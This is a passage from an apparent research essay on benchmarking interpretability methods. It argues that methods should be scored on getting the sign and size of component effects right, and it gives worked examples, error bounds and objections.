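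The calculation needs an estimate and a standard error for each effect, plus a distribution of true effects. Stephens estimates this distribution from all the effects together, assuming only that values become less common further from zero. His software takes about 20 seconds for 100,000 effects. If the true effects follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation τ, as in van Zwet and Cator's simplest model, the local false sign rate for an estimate b with standard error s is

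Φ(−(|b|/s) × τ/√(s² + τ²))

Take three heads, with s and τ both equal to 0.1.

| Estimated effect | Local false sign rate | Average for this head and those above it |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| +0.20 | 7.9% | 4.8% |
| +0.05 | 36% | 15% |

Each average estimates the share of signs that would be wrong if the list stopped at that row. A researcher willing to accept 5 percent wrong signs would report the first two and leave the third unknown.

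A benchmark can detect systematic errors that both approaches miss because they assume the estimates centre on the true effects. If a method reports 200 signs with an average local false sign rate of 2 percent, about 4 should be wrong. If direct interventions show that 30 are wrong, noise is a poor explanation. Correlation between estimates also complicates the comparison, since scores for different heads usually come from the same prompts.

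For attribution patching, a benchmark could also use the curvature of the output to decide when a sign is unknown. An estimate must have the right sign if its error is smaller than the estimate. Zhang and Wang proved that the error, relative to the estimate, is at most (1 + α) times their reliability score, where α reflects the terms beyond the second-order one. This means the sign is right when this product is below 1. The proof needs a bound on how quickly the curvature changes, which they could only estimate. The resulting limit on the remaining error held for 82 percent of component-prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95 percent in Gemma-2-2B. The rule can also mark a correct sign as unknown, as it would for the head L4H11, which has a reliability score of 1.32.

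### Two methods and twenty effects

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that researchers should judge interpretability methods by whether they lead to better decisions. Scores for detection and direction can lead researchers to opposite choices.

Suppose 20 of a model's components affect a harmful behaviour, all by the same amount, and their effects add up. An engineer wants to reduce the behaviour by weakening the components that promote it and strengthening those that suppress it. Each change reduces the behaviour by one unit if the engineer has the sign of the component's effect right, and increases it by one unit otherwise.

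| | Method P | Method Q |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Signs right, out of 20 | 12 | 19 |
| Net reduction from acting on all 20 | 12 − 8 = 4 | 19 − 1 = 18 |
| Share of the attainable reduction | 20% | 90% |

The share achieved equals twice the sign accuracy minus 1, so it is zero for a method that guesses the sign at random. A benchmark that used AUROC would rank P first.

The comparison favors Q because it assumes that the engineer acts on all 20 components with either method. Suppose instead that the model has 80 other components with no effect, and the engineer acts on the 20 components with the highest absolute scores from each method. If the scores of the two groups follow normal curves of equal width, P's list would contain about 15 of the real effects and Q's about 12. With the same sign accuracies as before, P achieves about 15 percent of the attainable reduction and Q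 about 52 percent. P would need to get about 84 percent of its signs right to match Q.

P is still better for an engineer who only wants a list of components to investigate, or who can test each sign directly. Twenty effects are also too few to measure sign accuracy well, because random guessing would get at least 12 signs right a quarter of the time.

The "unknown" option would make P more useful. Suppose P has good evidence for four signs, all correct, and guesses the other 16, getting eight right. Acting on the four alone reduces the behaviour by 4 units, the same as acting on all 20, and interferes far less with the model. Marking the other 16 "unknown" also shows the engineer which components to test. Under Huang and colleagues' half-credit rule, P scores 60 percent whether it guesses those 16 or marks them unknown, so the rule doesn't reward guessing on average. The scorecard reports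 the unknown share separately because the score doesn't distinguish these two cases and the difference matters to the engineer.

Counting correct signs can mislead when effects differ in size. In the ten-component example, method B gets two of the four signs right, but its mistakes are on the two largest effects. An engineer who acted on all four would gain 1.5 units and lose 3.5, leaving the behaviour 2 units worse. A benchmark should therefore also report sign accuracy with each effect weighted by its size.

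A wrong sign is more harmful still when a system acts on it repeatedly. Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, analyses a controller that keeps adjusting a model's activations until an internal estimate indicates that the output has reached its target. Suppose the estimate is accurate at the start and the controller runs until the estimated error is zero. Erramilli's equation then gives

true error remaining = starting error × (1 − actual response / expected response)

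If the output responds half as strongly as expected, half the error remains. If it responds as strongly as expected but in the opposite direction, the true error doubles while the controller registers success. In tests on 12 small transformers, the full equation predicted the sign of the final error correctly in 96 percent of conditions, and its predictions correlated with the actual errors at 0.95.

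ObserverBench reports the accuracy of an estimate separately from the harm caused by acting on it. In one safety task, a monitor detected violations with a perfect AUROC but used a limited number of interventions poorly because it did not account for the size of the harm each violation would cause.

### Objections

The minimum size m addresses the objection that signs near zero are noise, as Tardivel and Bogdan's threshold does for the lasso. Statistical significance is a poor substitute for a minimum size. In *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026) found that 67 percent of the pairs tested in gene experiments passed the significance threshold, some with minuscule effects. Many models predict one average response, and evaluators copy it across many simulated cells, which makes the prediction look far more certain than it is.

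The choice of m is debatable. Panagopoulos and colleagues found that changing the number of top genes changed the winner on precision 87 percent of the time, although rankings on the other measures were fairly stable. A designer can show results for several values of m. Each true effect should also be several standard errors from zero, or the benchmark will mark correct answers wrong.

A component's sign can also depend on the inputs and the output measure. Stating the measurement conditions in advance resolves most of this, but some components' effects will still reverse from prompt to prompt. Barez and colleagues propose a consistency measure for paraphrased prompts that equals the squared average effect divided by the average squared effect. It is 1 if the effect never changes and 0 if the average effect is zero, but it doesn't distinguish changes of sign from changes of size. An effect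 of +1 on nine prompts and −1 on the tenth scores 0.64, while an effect that alternates between +0.1 and +1.9 scores 0.55, even though it never reverses. A simpler solution is to measure the share of prompts on which the effect has its usual sign, and to label a component "mixed" if that share is too low. Methods would then get credit for answering "mixed" for those components.

Someone might reply that correlation and numerical error already take account of sign. They do, but they can give identical results to methods that differ completely on direction. Take a component's effects on four prompts and two sets of estimates:

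| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Correlation | Average error | Signs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | +3 | +1 | −1 | −3 | | | |
| Estimates three times too large | +9 | +3 | −3 | −9 | 1.0 | 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Estimates 4 too high | +7 | +5 | +3 | +1 | 1.0 | 4 | 2 of 4 |

Both of the survey's measures give a tie, because correlation ignores a constant shift and the average error doesn't depend on whether an estimate crosses zero. Such shifts are plausible, since Zhang and colleagues found that attribution patching's errors on a prompt often have the same sign. Real results show a milder version of the problem. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* reports rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.93 between a slope-based score and measured patching effects on maths and health questions, but the paper's sign rule, which uses that score, was wrong in 11 percent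 of cases.

A more practical objection is that an engineer who doubts the reported sign of an effect can change the component and see what happens. This is the best solution for a few components and a common, harmless behaviour, but it is less practical with thousands of components, or when the behaviour is too rare or dangerous to provoke. For a benchmark, researchers make these interventions once, on behaviours they can test safely, and others can use the results to judge when a method that takes less work is good enough. Good results on safe behaviours might not carry over to dangerous ones, which limits what any benchmark can offer.

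The backup heads that Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied show that direct interventions also need interpretation. In *reward-lens*, the components that contributed most to one model's helpfulness score were in its last layers, but patching had the largest effects in its first layers, probably because later layers depend on them. Interventions optimised for a large effect can also exaggerate its size. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) recommends comparing a learned direction with whole-state patching, which replaces the entire activation at the same place. If the learned direction moves the output by 3.0 and whole-state patching moves it by 1.2, then 3.0 measures what the direction can make the network do, and 1.2 measures what the network does by itself. A benchmark that used 3.0 as the true effect would penalise a method that correctly estimated 1.2.

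The last objection is that more scores give researchers more chances to report only the flattering ones. If ten equally good methods compete on five unrelated scores, each has a 41 percent chance of coming first on at least one. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* acknowledges a related problem. Its sign test came after a test of average effects had failed, and switching tests changed the question.

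However, a single combined score would hide important differences. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) evaluates attempts to correct a model's answers, and reports wrong answers rescued separately from right answers broken. Rescuing 10 answers and breaking none has the same net result as rescuing 60 and breaking 50, but the second is much riskier. A benchmark should also report sign errors separately, because a good average could hide a few harmful reversals.

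Fixing the rules in advance is a better protection. Barez and colleagues ask researchers to report results on every dimension of their framework, not only the favourable ones. ObserverBench sets the task, the permitted actions and the measure of harm before anyone submits a method, and it publishes no overall ranking across different kinds of task. A benchmark for direction and size could similarly fix m and the main score for each safety use in advance, then publish the whole scorecard for every entry.
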